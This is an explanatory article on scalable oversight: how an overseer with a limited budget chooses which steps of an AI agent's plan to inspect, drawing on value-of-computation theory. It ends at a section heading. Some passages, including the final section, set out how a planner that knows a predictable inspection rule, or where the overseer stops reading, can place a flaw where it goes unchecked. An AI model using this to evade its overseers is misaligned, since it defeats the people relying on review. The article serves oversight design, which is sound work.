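# Allocating a Limited Oversight Budget Across the Branches of an AI Plan

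## Plan trees, inspection budgets and the overseer's decision

An AI agent given a large task, such as moving a company's customer database to a new provider, often writes a plan before it acts. An overseer then approves or rejects the plan. The overseer may be a person, a team, or another AI system that people have reason to trust. Long plans contain more steps than any overseer has time to check, so the overseer needs an allocation rule, a procedure for deciding which parts of the plan to examine next and when to stop. Under such a rule, the overseer might choose the check most likely to improve the decision, choose checks at random, examine a suspected fault that an opposing AI points out, or sample checks using probabilities computed against the most damaging plan possible. The choice of rule matters most when the planner knows the rule and can write the plan to suit it.

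The problem belongs to scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research on how to judge AI behaviour when checking it directly is too hard or too expensive.

### From a goal to a tree

The idea of a plan as a tree is older than language models. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) describes two types of task in hierarchical task network planning, primitive and abstract. An agent can execute a primitive task directly, but the planner must first replace an abstract task with a network of smaller tasks by applying a decomposition method. The planner repeats this until only primitive tasks remain. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) defines the record of these replacements as a decomposition tree, with the initial abstract task at the root and the primitive tasks as leaves.

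A plan tree is the same object seen from the overseer's side. If the root is "move the customer database", the branches might be "convert the records", "set access rights", "switch the applications over" and "shut down the old server", each of which divides into single steps.

Several recent agent systems let people work on such structures. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) plans long web tasks with AND/OR trees and lets a person correct a bad breakdown into sub-goals at any level. *Plover* (2026), an interface for agents that operate graphical software, lets users inspect and revise a plan before approving it and compare a proposed repair side by side with the current version. Tools like these let a person intervene almost anywhere in a plan, but they leave open the separate problem of deciding where to intervene.

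Expanding a node means asking for its children so that they become visible, while inspecting a node means spending effort to judge whether it is sound. Expanding "convert the records" might show a step called "map old fields to new fields", but only an inspection would show that the mapping drops every customer's consent settings. Such a step is a flaw, which here means any unsound or harmful step, whether the planner included it by mistake or on purpose.

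If every node has $q$ children and the tree is $d$ levels deep, it has $q^d$ leaves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this tree in a mathematical model of oversight, where checking every leaf requires the human judge to answer $q^d$ questions. That is 16 questions with four children and two levels, and 10,000 with ten children and four levels. At five minutes each, 10,000 questions would take the overseer about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. A fifth level would multiply that time by ten, and an overseer whose capacity doubled every year would need more than three years to be able to check it.

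### Truncation

Truncation means stopping the tree at a fixed depth or size, which creates artificial leaves, and judging what lies below them unseen or by estimate. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the chess game tree at about $10^{47}$ positions, so even the earliest chess programs stopped at a shallow depth and scored the positions there with a rule of thumb, mostly a count of the pieces. According to *Research Re* (2024), truncation works in practice because a child node's value is usually related to its parent's.

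A program that stops every line at the same depth also misses what happens one move later. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess engine, explains that a deeper limit does not cure this "horizon effect" because the search still misses what lies beyond the new limit. The remedy in chess is to search selected lines past the limit until the position settles.

An overseer truncates a plan by approving a step such as "convert the records" after reading only its one-line summary. This is less reliable than the chess program's evaluation, which counts pieces that are actually on the board, because the planner writes the summary. The summary matches the steps below it only if the planner makes it match, and a planner that knows where the overseer stops reading can put a flaw just below that point.

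### What an inspection costs

A 2024 Alignment Forum post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that AI actions a person would understand after a long investigation are a more central case for oversight than the usual example, actions too subtle for any human to understand. People don't have time to investigate every action at that length, so a developer has to set an oversight budget per action. The budget determines how subtle a flaw has to be to go undetected, and better methods give more accuracy for each hour of human time.

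Allocation rules make sense in this setting. If a flaw is too subtle for the whole project's budget to expose, no choice of where to look will help. In the discussion beneath the post, the author explains that the human inspector only needs to know how good the offered solution to a sub-problem is, not what the best solution would be.

In programming, human review is already struggling to keep up with AI output. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer with the help of AI. Pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share that received substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later reverted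 fell slightly, though He and colleagues point out that their measures miss incidents and harm to maintainability. They list how to allocate scarce human attention across AI output as an open question.

Overseers also become less attentive as they review more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run a single action. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own code, so people with more at stake might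 do better. Even so, the figures support inspecting fewer steps more carefully. A reviewer who glances at every step and catches 13.6% of flaws does worse than one who reads a random quarter of the steps carefully enough to miss nothing in them, and so catches 25% of flaws on average.

### A tree of decisions in front of a user

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system that takes people through a tree one node at a time. The user is a non-expert who wants a website and can say only roughly what it should do. An AI agent turns the request into a tree under five headings, from product overview to user experience design. It walks the tree depth-first and asks closed questions at each leaf. The user picks or ranks options, or answers "DontCare" or "DontKnow". The agent summarises the answers, adds them to a running record and adjusts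 the tree accordingly. When no node is left open, it writes a requirements document.

The score was the share of the user's true requirements that the document met, over 37 test cases in which a language model played the user. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the document, the tree scored 0.554, compared with 0.359 for free-form conversation. The paper's abstract reports this as a 54% gain, which somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because Google's command-line tool scored 0.464 with no conversation. Compared with the equivalent command-line tools for the other two models, the tree raised the score from 0.481 to 0.670 with GPT-5, but from 0.597 to only 0.618 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The only real user tested was a hired non-expert who worked through 10 cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more nodes.

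The system has no rule for allocating the user's attention. Its loop ends when the user has visited every node, which is practical for a website's requirements but not for a tree with 10,000 leaves. The AI also controls the tree. In the GPT-5 and Claude runs, the model that wrote the document also asked the questions and redrew the tree, so a deceptive model would decide what the user sees. This arrangement does little harm when the only obstacle is that the user's wishes are vague, which is the case Zhou and colleagues had in mind; they say the framework is not meant for safety-critical domains.

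### From verdicts on steps to a verdict on the plan

An overseer who has judged some steps of a plan needs an aggregator, a function that turns those verdicts into a verdict on the whole plan. As Li and colleagues define it, an aggregator takes the answers to a node's children and returns an answer for the node, which must be right whenever all the children's answers are right.

The strictest aggregator is AND, which requires every child to be sound, so a single flaw makes the whole plan fail. If exactly one of $n$ steps is flawed, inspecting one step at random finds the flaw with probability $1/n$.

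A majority claim can be far easier to check. Li and colleagues consider an AI that defends a research claim by saying that most published papers in the field support it. Suppose the AI reports that two thirds of the papers do. If there is no such majority, at most half of the papers support the claim, so at least a sixth of all the papers must be falsely reported as supporting it. A checker who picks a paper at random from the reported two thirds therefore finds a false report with probability at least $(1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4$, regardless of the number of papers.

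That depends on the margin, though. If the AI reports that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false report overturns the result, so the checker has to inspect all 50. A bare majority is therefore nearly as brittle as AND. The gap between a bare majority and a wide margin becomes very large over several levels. A tree with 99 children per node and three levels has 970,299 leaves, yet with a two-thirds margin at every node, one random walk from the root ends on a false leaf with probability at least 1/64.

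The steps of a plan that an agent will carry out usually combine like AND, so the plan is safe only if every step is safe. If one step deletes the only backup, fifteen sound steps do not make up for it. An OR node in an AND/OR tree lists alternatives, and only one has to work for the plan to reach its goal. But if the agent might take any of them, a harmful alternative makes the plan unsafe, so the overseer has to check them all or find out which one will run.

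Verdicts given as probabilities are also difficult to combine. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that existing oversight protocols cannot recombine sub-tasks whose outcomes are uncertain and correlated. If four steps are each judged 95% likely to be sound, the probability that all four are sound cannot be calculated from those verdicts alone, because it depends on how the errors are related. It is 81% if the errors are independent, and 95% if the only source of error is a shared misunderstanding that would spoil all four steps together.

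### Approve or reject: a running example

The overseer finally either approves or rejects the plan. In the running example, approving a sound plan is worth 1, approving a flawed plan is worth −3, and rejecting either is worth 0. If the overseer believes the plan is flawed with probability $p$, approval has an expected value of $(1-p) - 3p = 1 - 4p$. The overseer should therefore approve when $p$ is below 25% and reject when it is above.

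The plan has four branches, A to D, with four steps each, and the aggregator is AND. The plan has a 20% chance of being flawed, and if it is, exactly one step is flawed. That step is in A with probability 70% and in each of the other branches with probability 10%, and it is equally likely to be any of the four steps in its branch.

| Branch | Steps | Chance that the plan has its flaw here | Chance per step |
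|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14% | 3.5% |
| B | 4 | 2% | 0.5% |
| C | 4 | 2% | 0.5% |
| D | 4 | 2% | 0.5% |

The overseer has a budget of four inspections, each covering one step. Expanding the tree doesn't use any of this budget, so the overseer can see the names of all sixteen steps. We assume that inspecting a step always reveals any flaw in it and never makes a sound step look flawed. This is optimistic given how Anthropic's testers performed, but it lets us study where the overseer should look separately from how accurately it inspects.

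With no inspections at all, the overseer approves, since 20% is below the threshold, and expects $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. An overseer who could check everything would approve the sound plans, reject the rest and expect 0.8. Inspection can therefore add at most 0.6. Let $c$ be the probability that the rule finds the flaw when there is one. The overseer rejects on finding it and otherwise approves, because a clean result only lowers the probability of a flaw. The expected value is then

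$$0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 \times (1 - c) = 0.2 + 0.6c.$$

The payoffs and the 20% stay fixed, so rules differ only in $c$. An inspection's value of information is the gain an overseer can expect from learning its result.

### Three kinds of planner

The size of $c$ depends on how the flaw got where it is, and the same rule can do well against one planner and badly against another.

A planner whose mistakes are unintentional makes most of them where the work is hard. The table describes such a planner. Converting records is intricate, so most of its mistakes fall in A. The overseer can learn the odds of a mistake in each branch from earlier plans, and those odds don't change when the overseer changes the rule.

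A planner that hides flaws without knowing the rule is harder to interpret. It might avoid A because difficult work tends to attract attention, and hide the flaw in a dull step of D. The record of honest mistakes then misleads the overseer. But the planner is also guessing, and its choice does not change when the rule does.

The informed planner knows the allocation rule but not the outcome of its random draws. It could learn the rule from a published policy or infer it from a long record of which plans passed. It then knows exactly which steps the overseer will open if the rule is deterministic, but only the odds if the rule is random. Li and colleagues use this kind of opponent to prove limits on what a checker can do. They fix the checker, work out how often it queries each leaf, and then choose a set of errors that changes the answer at the root but falls on leaves the checker seldom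 queries.

The overseer based the 70% for branch A on honest mistakes. That figure no longer describes the plan if the planner is informed, because the planner will put the flaw in whichever step makes $c$ smallest.

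## Choosing the next inspection by its expected value

An overseer who can make only a few inspections could use each one where its result is most likely to improve the final decision. This requires estimating how likely each step is to be flawed and calculating the value of a verdict on that step. The calculation comes from 1960s decision theory, and computer scientists have since developed it mainly for programs that play games and search for plans.

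### From the value of information to the value of computation

In 1966 Ronald Howard published a theory of how much information is worth to someone making a decision. The value is the expected payoff of deciding with the information minus the expected payoff of deciding without it, so information that could not change the decision is worth nothing. The upper limit is the value of perfect information, which is 0.6 in the running example.

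According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson pointed out in 1968 that the same calculation could be used to choose what to think about, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed these suggestions into a general theory, rational metareasoning, in two works published in 1991. Their theory treats a computation, such as looking at one more line of play, as an action that uses resources and has an uncertain result. Its value is the expected improvement in the move the program eventually makes. They applied the theory to a program that played Othello, with encouraging results.

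An inspection fits this description because reading a step of the migration plan changes only what the overseer knows before approving or rejecting, and moves no data.

### The metalevel decision process

Metareasoning separates the decision about the world (approve or reject) from the metalevel decision about what to examine first. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2027) gives a general form of the metalevel decision for any procedure whose only lasting effects are its final output and the resources it used.

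The starting point is whatever the decision-maker doesn't know, which for the overseer is whether the plan has a flaw and where. After $t$ computations there is a history

$$h_t = ((c_1, y_1), \dots, (c_t, y_t)),$$

a list of what the overseer examined and what each examination showed. The history determines which computations are available next, since nobody can inspect a step before expanding the node above it. Each available computation $c$ has a cost $\tau(c,h)$. One further action, stop, is always available, and on stopping the overseer makes whichever final decision has the lowest expected loss.

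Regret is a convenient loss for the overseer. It is the difference in payoff between the decision made and the best decision given whether the plan is actually flawed. Approving a flawed plan has a regret of 3, rejecting a sound plan has a regret of 1, and a correct decision has none. Let $R(h)$ be the expected regret from stopping at history $h$. Before any inspection, the expected regret is $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ for approving and $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ for rejecting, so the overseer would approve and $R = 0.6$.

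Now let $V_b(h)$ be the lowest expected loss that the overseer can achieve with a budget of $b$ left. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

$$V_b(h) = \min\Big\{ R(h),\ \min_{c\,:\,\tau(c,h)\le b} \mathbb{E}\big[V_{b-\tau(c,h)}(h \oplus (c,Y_c)) \mid h\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $Y_c$ is the unknown result of $c$, and $h \oplus (c,Y_c)$ is the history with that result added. The first term is the loss from stopping now. The second is the loss from running the best available computation and then using the rest of the budget as well as possible. One solves the equation by working backwards from histories with no budget left, where $V_0 = R$.

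The equation gives two measures of what a computation is worth. Its dynamic value is the reduction in loss when the best possible use of the remaining budget follows it:

$$\mathrm{VOC}^{*}_b(c \mid h) = R(h) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{b-\tau(c,h)}(h \oplus (c,Y_c)) \mid h\big].$$

Its myopic value is the reduction in loss when the overseer decides immediately afterwards:

$$\mathrm{VOC}_1(c \mid h) = R(h) - \mathbb{E}\big[R(h \oplus (c,Y_c)) \mid h\big].$$

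The myopic value is much easier to calculate, and it is never negative, because the overseer can always ignore the result. In a variant of the process, each computation reduces the overseer's payoff instead of drawing on a fixed budget, and the overseer continues only while some computation is worth more than that reduction.

Tuisov also proves that, when there are finitely many possible computations and results, some deterministic rule is optimal, so randomising cannot improve on it. The proof takes the probabilities of flaws as given, which is reasonable for honest mistakes but not for a planner that adapts to the rule.

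### Working through the plan

Suppose the overseer has a single inspection and uses it on a step in branch A. The inspection has a 3.5% chance of exposing the flaw, in which case the overseer rejects the plan and avoids a loss of 3. It is therefore worth $0.035 \times 3 = 0.105$, while inspecting a step in B, C or D is worth only $0.005 \times 3 = 0.015$. After a clean result in A, the chance of exposing the flaw at each remaining step there rises slightly to 3.6%, so the overseer should continue in A. Using all four inspections in A is worth 0.42, compared with 0.15 for one inspection in each branch.

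Choosing myopically gives the best result here because every inspection in A has positive value on its own. That changes if the loss from approving a flawed plan rises from 3 to 5. Approval is then worth $(1-p) - 5p = 1 - 6p$, so the overseer should approve only when the probability of a flaw is below 16.7%. At 20%, the overseer rejects by default. One clean inspection in A lowers the probability to 17.1%, which is still too high to approve, and finding the flaw would only confirm the rejection, so the inspection has a myopic value of 0.

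A second clean inspection lowers the probability to 14.0%, and the overseer now approves. Two clean results occur with probability 93%, and approval is then worth 0.161. The two inspections are therefore worth 0.15 together, although either one alone is worth nothing.

| Inspections in A | Chance of a flaw if all are clean | Total value, loss of 3 | Total value, loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0 | 0 |
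| 1 | 17.1% | 0.105 | 0 |
| 2 | 14.0% | 0.210 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 10.6% | 0.315 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 0.420 | 0.500 |

At a loss of 5, all sixteen steps have a myopic value of 0 at the start, so a myopic rule gives the overseer no reason to start inspecting. With four inspections available, the Bellman equation gives a step in A a dynamic value of 0.5 and a step in B a dynamic value of 0.35. Nearly all of the 0.35 comes from the three inspections in A that the overseer can still make afterward. Dynamic values are therefore good for comparing first inspections, but they don't measure the value of a single inspection on its own.

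Hay and colleagues write that myopic rules typically fail by stopping too early, since changing a decision often takes more than one computation. They also prove that the optimal rule would continue whenever a myopic rule would. An overseer can therefore trust a myopic calculation that favors another inspection but should be suspicious of one that favors stopping.

The suspicion is unnecessary if the myopic rule would also stop at every later point the process could reach. Suppose the loss is 3, each inspection takes overseer time worth 0.05, and all four steps inspected in A have come back clean. Inspecting any remaining step is worth less than 0.02, and that stays true however many of them the overseer clears, so stopping is optimal. If the loss is 5 and inspections take the same time, the myopic rule stops before the first inspection, for a net value of 0, but inspecting A until the flaw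 turns up or no steps remain has an expected net value of about 0.31.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem. A manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and can run a limited number of slow weather simulations. Evacuating a city counts as a loss of 1, and failing to evacuate a badly hit city counts as a loss of 20. Each city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage, so without simulations the manager would evacuate it. In the paper's model, one reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5%, where the expected loss from staying equals the loss from evacuating, so the manager gains nothing. Two reassuring simulations lower it to 3.3%, which makes staying the better choice, and the option of running two is worth about 0.29 per city.

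### Why the most informative inspection may not be the most valuable

A tempting shortcut is to inspect whatever would reduce uncertainty the most. The usual measure is information gain, the expected fall in entropy:

$$I(Z;Y_c \mid h) = H(Z \mid h) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(Z \mid h, Y_c)\big],$$

where $Z$ is the thing the overseer wants to know and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that nearly always lands heads has an entropy close to zero.

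Tuisov shows that this shortcut is exactly correct under logarithmic loss, where information gain equals myopic value. Suppose the final output is a forecast $q$ that assigns a probability to each possible value of $Z$, and the loss is $-\log q(Z)$, which is large for confident errors. The expected loss of the best forecast is then the entropy of $Z$, so the fall in expected loss equals the fall in entropy.

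An overseer who must approve or reject the plan has a different loss. One inspection in A yields 0.085 bits about whether the plan is flawed, regardless of whether the loss from a flawed plan is 3 or 5, because information gain depends only on the probabilities. But the inspection's myopic value is 0.105 in one case and 0 in the other.

The two measures can disagree by any factor. In Tuisov's counterexample, the decision-maker has to guess two independent facts. $X$ is a fair coin flip, and $W$ is true with a smaller probability $q$. The loss from a wrong guess is $1/(1+\epsilon)$ for $W$ and only $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ for $X$. One computation reveals $X$ and another reveals $W$. Revealing $X$ always yields more information, a full bit, but its value is only $\epsilon/(2q)$ times that of revealing $W$, a ratio that can be arbitrarily small.

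In the plan, let $X$ be whether the new database will write dates with the day or the month first, and let $W$ be whether a step deletes the only backup. With $q = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, checking the date format yields 1 bit and checking the backup yields 0.47 bits, but the date check has only a twentieth of the backup check's value. An overseer who always checks whatever seems most uncertain could spend the whole budget on questions like the date format.

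Low information does limit value. Tuisov proves that if the loss depends only on $Z$ and never exceeds $L_{\max}$, then

$$\mathrm{VOC}_1(c \mid h) \le L_{\max}\sqrt{I(Z;Y_c \mid h)/2},$$

with information in natural units (one bit is 0.693 of them). For a step in A with a loss of 3, the bound is about 0.52, five times the true value of 0.105. An overseer could use such a bound to discard inspections that reveal next to nothing, but not to rank the rest.

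The value of an inspection also depends on the alternatives, so an overseer cannot simply give each step a fixed priority score and work down the list. Hay and colleagues demonstrate this with three options. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and option 3 has a known value. If option 3 is worth 0, the decision-maker would pick option 2 by default. Observing option 1 is then worth 0.25 before costs, and observing option 2 is worth nothing because it remains the best choice whatever the result. If option 3 is worth 1, observing option 2 is better than observing option 1, because the decision-maker can switch to option 3 if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25. Options 1 and 2 are the same in both cases, so a score based on each option alone cannot produce this reversal.

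### What it is worth to open a node

Expanding a node may produce no verdict, but it has value because it makes other inspections possible. Tuisov calls this option value. Inspecting a leaf has no option value because its worth comes entirely from its verdict, alone or combined with later ones.

So far, the running example has let the overseer see all sixteen steps without using any of the budget. Suppose instead that B, C and D are open but A is closed, that opening A uses one unit of the budget, as an inspection does, and that the overseer can't tell from the names of A's steps which is flawed. With a loss of 3, opening A has a myopic value of 0, and inspecting any open step has a myopic value of 0.015. A myopic overseer therefore uses all four units on B, C and D, for a total value of 0.06. Opening A and inspecting three of its steps has a value of 0.315.

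The best move also depends on how much budget remains. With two units left, opening A and inspecting one step is worth 0.105, while inspecting two open steps elsewhere is worth 0.03. With one unit left, opening A is worth nothing, because the overseer would have no budget left to use what it reveals.

An overseer can give expansion some value without solving the whole problem by assuming that it resolves everything below the node. Tuisov makes this assumption for programs that look for short routes through a graph, adds a simple model of the error in their estimates of route length, and recovers the ordering of weighted A\*, a standard search algorithm. For branch A, the assumption would give a value of 0.42 regardless of the budget. It would be reasonable to open A on that basis with four units left, but the overseer would also open A with one unit left, and that unit would be wasted.

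*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) explains option value with two rooms, one containing two boxes and the other five. Every box holds an unknown sum drawn from the same distribution. You choose a room and then take one box from it. The rooms are equally good if you must take a box blind, but the room with five is better if you can look inside the boxes after entering. When each box holds either nothing or $100 with equal probability, a blind choice is worth $50 on average in either room, while looking first raises this to $75 in the small room and about $97 in the large one.

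The analogy is exact for a searcher that can take the best alternative and discard the others. A plan whose steps must all be sound works differently, because the overseer can't keep the good steps and drop the bad ones. Opening a node gives the overseer the option to change the verdict on the whole plan, and extra child nodes are no advantage if they only spread the same risk over more steps.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing What to Observe*, tested whether AI models adjust to the remaining budget when they choose what to read. In their task, a routing field on a form identifies which of two price tables contains the answer. With two reads left, the model should read the field and then the correct table, for an expected accuracy of 100%. With one read left, it should open either table, for an expected accuracy of 75%, because reading the field would reveal no price and the model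 would have to guess, with 50% accuracy. Liu and colleagues gave each model forty pairs of decisions that differed only in the number of reads left.

None of the five open-weight vision-language models made the optimal switch in any of the 40 pairs. Two of them read the routing field in every pair at both budgets, and a third did so in 39 of the 40. Under a separate protocol, GPT-5 mini switched correctly in all 48 pairs. GPT-4.1 switched in 44 of 48 pairs when given only a text map of the form, but never when it also received an image. The open-weight models had to answer without a reasoning phase and the hosted models were 2025 versions, so the failures are weak evidence about what a newer model could do with a reasoning phase.

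The open-weight models made the opposite mistake from a myopic rule, which would never open the routing field. A test with only two reads would have missed this, because with that budget a fixed habit of opening the field looks the same as good planning. Anyone testing an AI system as an overseer should therefore vary the budget. There is also some evidence that a model can use the correct action values when it has them. GPT-4.1 chose optimally in 48 of 96 decisions where the alternatives were close in value, and in all 96 once Liu and colleagues supplied the exact value of each action.

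Three of the open-weight models showed a different weakness in longer sequences. Each played 160 episodes in which the first read pointed to one of two further fields, and that field pointed to one of four answers. The models lost less than one percentage point of expected accuracy on their first reads, but 22 to 27 points on their second and third reads combined, because they often failed to follow where the earlier results pointed. Their overall accuracy was 54% to 58% on questions with two possible answers.

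### When the payoff lies several levels down

Looking two steps ahead is enough to open A in the example, but plans are often nested more deeply. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) studies how far looking ahead can help in automated science, where building an instrument reveals nothing by itself but allows a decisive measurement later. A nested plan has the same structure if the overseer has to expand three levels of branches before reaching the step that matters.

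Hassoon and Dredze consider planners that score each action by the information obtainable within $d$ steps. The planner wants to learn a hidden yes-or-no fact, and it can always make a weak measurement that is right slightly more than half the time. It can also build a chain of $d+1$ tools, after which one measurement reveals the fact exactly. Starting the chain yields no information within $d$ steps, so the planner always prefers the weak measurement. If that measurement is right 51% of the time, reaching 95% confidence takes roughly 3,300 of them on average. With a horizon of three steps, the chain route takes five actions. Hassoon and Dredze prove that for any fixed horizon, making the weak measurement less accurate can increase the ratio between the two action counts without limit.

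They also ran a simulation in which the hidden system was a logic circuit. The planner had a budget of 30 units and could measure the target properly only after building two tools, which used 3 units each. A greedy rule that maximised information gain per unit of budget built no tools and did not reach the required confidence in any of 100 generated worlds. A planner that estimated how much budget it would still need, including for tools, gave the correct answer in all 100 and used 9.2 units on average.

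Hassoon and Dredze designed this testbed to bring out the failure, and they don't claim that real scientific problems are often built this way. The successful planner also had a complete and accurate map of which tool led to which measurement. An overseer facing a closed branch has only the planner's one-line summary and may not know how many levels lie beneath the branch.

### Approximations and how well they work

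Solving the Bellman equation exactly soon becomes impractical. If each inspection has two possible results, four inspections among sixteen steps can produce up to 726,753 histories, and four among 10,000 leaves can produce about $1.6 \times 10^{17}$. The running example can be solved by hand only because many of its histories are equivalent and because finding a flaw settles the decision.

Researchers developed most of the practical approximations for programs that choose their own computations, and the experiments below test only those programs, not people inspecting a plan that someone else wrote. A program can repeat a quick simulation thousands of times, and the average becomes more accurate with each repetition. But a human inspection takes minutes, a second reading by the same person mostly repeats the first verdict, and attention fades, as it did among Anthropic's testers.

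The blinkered rule of Hay and colleagues corrects the myopic rule's tendency to stop early. For each option, it calculates the value of making any number of further computations about that option, assuming the program will make no more computations about the others. This splits one large problem into a small problem for each option. In the small problems they analyse, the optimal number of samples has an upper limit, which is 22 when each sample subtracts 0.01 from the payoff.

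The experiment used 25 options, each with an unknown chance of success, over 1,000 trials and a wide range of penalties per sample. The score counted both the quality of the final choice and the total sampling penalty. The blinkered rule clearly beat every alternative. The myopic rule stopped improving as the penalty per sample shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice.

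An overseer gets less from this method because there are only two options, and one of them, rejection, has a known value of 0. Every inspection bears on the value of approval, so there is nothing to split. Dividing the problem by branch instead would find the value of 0.5 in branch A, but it could fail when the risk is spread out. Suppose the 20% risk is spread evenly over the sixteen steps and approving a flawed plan loses 6. Clearing a whole branch would still leave the plan too risky to approve, so inspecting any single branch appears to have no value. Yet six clean inspections across two branches would be worth 0.05.

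Another group of methods modifies Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program evaluates moves by simulating many random continuations and concentrating on promising ones. The standard version, UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

$$\bar{X}_i + \sqrt{\frac{c \log n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{X}_i$ is the average result of move $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has tried it, $n$ is the total number of trials and $c$ is a constant. The formula comes from the problem of playing slot machines with unknown odds, where every pull wins or loses real money. As Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, point out, simulated moves win or lose nothing, and only the move that the program finally plays counts. Once the best move is clear, there's no reason to keep trying it.

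They therefore use a different rule for the first move of each simulation. One version gives half the trials to the move that currently looks best and divides the rest equally among the others. Another replaces $\log n$ with $\sqrt{n}$ in the standard formula, which gives more trials to neglected moves. Deeper in the tree they keep the standard formula, because the goal there is to estimate how good a position is rather than to choose a move.

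In 10,000 randomly generated problems with 32 options each, at least one of the two versions chose better final options than the standard formula at every number of samples, and the $\sqrt{n}$ version did best when samples were plentiful. Both versions also beat the standard formula in two-level trees designed so that uniform sampling would do poorly, except for the $\sqrt{n}$ version when samples were few. This advantage grew as the number of first moves increased from 16 to 64. In a sailing problem, the modified searches were also less sensitive to the choice of $c$.

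Tolpin and Shimony could not use myopic value directly for the first move, because a single simulation often can't change which move looks best. They proposed a rough estimate that multiplies the possible gain from switching moves by a bound on the probability that further samples would cause a switch. Hay and colleagues added a version of this estimate to Pachi, a strong Go program, and played it against Pachi with ordinary UCT on a 9×9 board. The modified program won 64% of games at 10,000 simulations per move. Part of the gain came from stopping early on easy moves and saving the unused simulations for later ones. An overseer with a shared budget for many plans could save inspections in the same way.

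Sezener and Dayan place lower and upper bounds on a move's true value under a limited budget. The lower bound, the static value, is the move's value if the program learns nothing more before choosing later moves, like taking a box without looking inside, and the upper bound, the dynamic value, is its value if the program learns everything first, like looking in every box. The program can then choose the computation that most increases the expected static or dynamic value of its best move.

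In a tree with 128 uncertain endpoints and at most 128 samples, the rule based on static values did best when the endpoints' values were correlated and tied with a Bayesian version of UCT when they were independent. In a small game of peg solitaire, the static rule did best with few samples. With many samples, the dynamic rule matched the strongest competitor and beat the others. Both results fit the definitions, because the static rule assumes no further learning, which is nearly right when few samples remain. The dynamic rule takes a lot of computation, and Sezener and Dayan did not run it on the 128-endpoint tree, where moves had random outcomes.

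Callaway and colleagues had a program learn how much weight to give each bound. They estimate the value of a computation as a weighted mixture of its myopic value, the value of perfect information about everything, and the value of perfect information about the facts it bears on, minus a weighted penalty for computing. The program tries different weights on many practice problems and keeps the ones that score highest. With two to five uncertain options, the learned rule scored 0.654, compared with 0.660 for the optimal rule, 0.656 for the blinkered rule and 0.60 for the myopic rule. A program that always used its full allowance of computations scored only 0.20, because each computation carried a penalty.

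The learned rule achieved 98.4% of the optimum on small trees where Callaway and colleagues could calculate it. On trees of up to six levels, it scored 0.392 per move, against 0.307 for the myopic rule, and its lead grew with tree height. In the tornado problem, it beat an even division of simulations among 10 or 30 cities for every simulation length they tried, and it took only a few milliseconds to choose each simulation. An overseer with records of thousands of past plans could learn weights in the same way if someone had established which of those plans were flawed.

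### When the probabilities are wrong

All of these methods depend on the estimated chance of a flaw in each step, but small errors do limited harm. Liu and colleagues show that if every estimated value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, choosing the highest estimate loses at most $2\epsilon$. When the loss is 3, a step in A is worth 0.09 more than a step elsewhere, so the overseer still starts in A if each estimated value is off by less than 0.045.

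Larger errors can make inspection worse than useless. Suppose a new version of the planner has become good at converting records, so that only 10% of flaws now fall in A and 30% fall in each of the other branches. The overseer still relies on the old figures and spends all four inspections in A. If they find no flaws, the overseer believes the chance of a flaw is 7.0%, but it is actually 18.4%. With a loss of 5, the overseer then approves plans it should reject and earns −0.1 on average, when rejecting every plan without looking would have earned 0. This shift can come from an honest planner that improves unevenly or from an informed planner that causes it on purpose.

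## How a planner can exploit a rule it can predict

In the running example, with a loss of 3 for approving a flawed plan, an overseer who follows the value-based rule spends all four inspections in branch A and finds 70% of honest flaws. A planner that knows this puts its flaw in B, C or D, and the overseer finds nothing. The detection probability $c$ falls from 0.7 to 0, and the expected value of the decision falls from 0.62 to 0.2, the same as with no inspections.

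With a loss of 5, the inspections do harm, as they did when the overseer relied on outdated figures. The overseer approves because of four clean results in A, although the chance of a flaw is still 20%. The average result is −0.2, compared with 0 from rejecting every plan. These figures assume that the share of flawed plans stays at 20%, but a planner certain of escaping detection could put a flaw in every plan.

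Moving the inspections to B wouldn't help, because the planner would move the flaw to A. In game theory, this is the planner's best response, the choice that does best against a known strategy. Every deterministic rule with four inspections has the same problem, including rules that adapt to what the overseer finds. As long as each result is clean, the overseer will always open the same four steps, so the planner can work out which ones they are and put the flaw in one of the other twelve.

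### Why the optimality result no longer applies

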